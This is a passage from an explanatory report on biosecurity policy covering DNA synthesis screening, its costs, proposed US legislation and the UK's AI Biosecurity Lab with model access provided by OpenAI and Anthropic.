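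Screening also depends on what the screener recognises as dangerous. The DNA supplier Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most current systems compare an order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. That method suits the known agents in OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 better than the novel ones in CB-2. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends basing risk tiers on what a sequence does. Pannu and colleagues similarly want AI tests to measure capabilities instead of knowledge of listed organisms.

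Gammack says screening is expensive for suppliers, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a customer, which gives competitors that skip it an advantage. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for laboratories' biosafety officers, and Endy doubts that NIST will have the money to do its part in time.

Congress is considering two bills that could extend screening to private customers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI as well as by DNA manufacturers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that a national law may also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

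### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, has much less to do with controlling access. According to the government's description, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its stated first tasks do not include trials of how much chatbots help novices.

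The companies' share of the funding is largely access to their models. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. The access is vetted and for defensive work, because the lab's scientists may need advanced abilities that developers withhold from the public. The government has set aside another £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

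The lab's plans for earlier detection and faster vaccines would help against a natural epidemic, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release, so they would be useful even if language models add little to the risk. They would offer less protection against an attack that does not spread, or one that does its damage before a treatment is ready.
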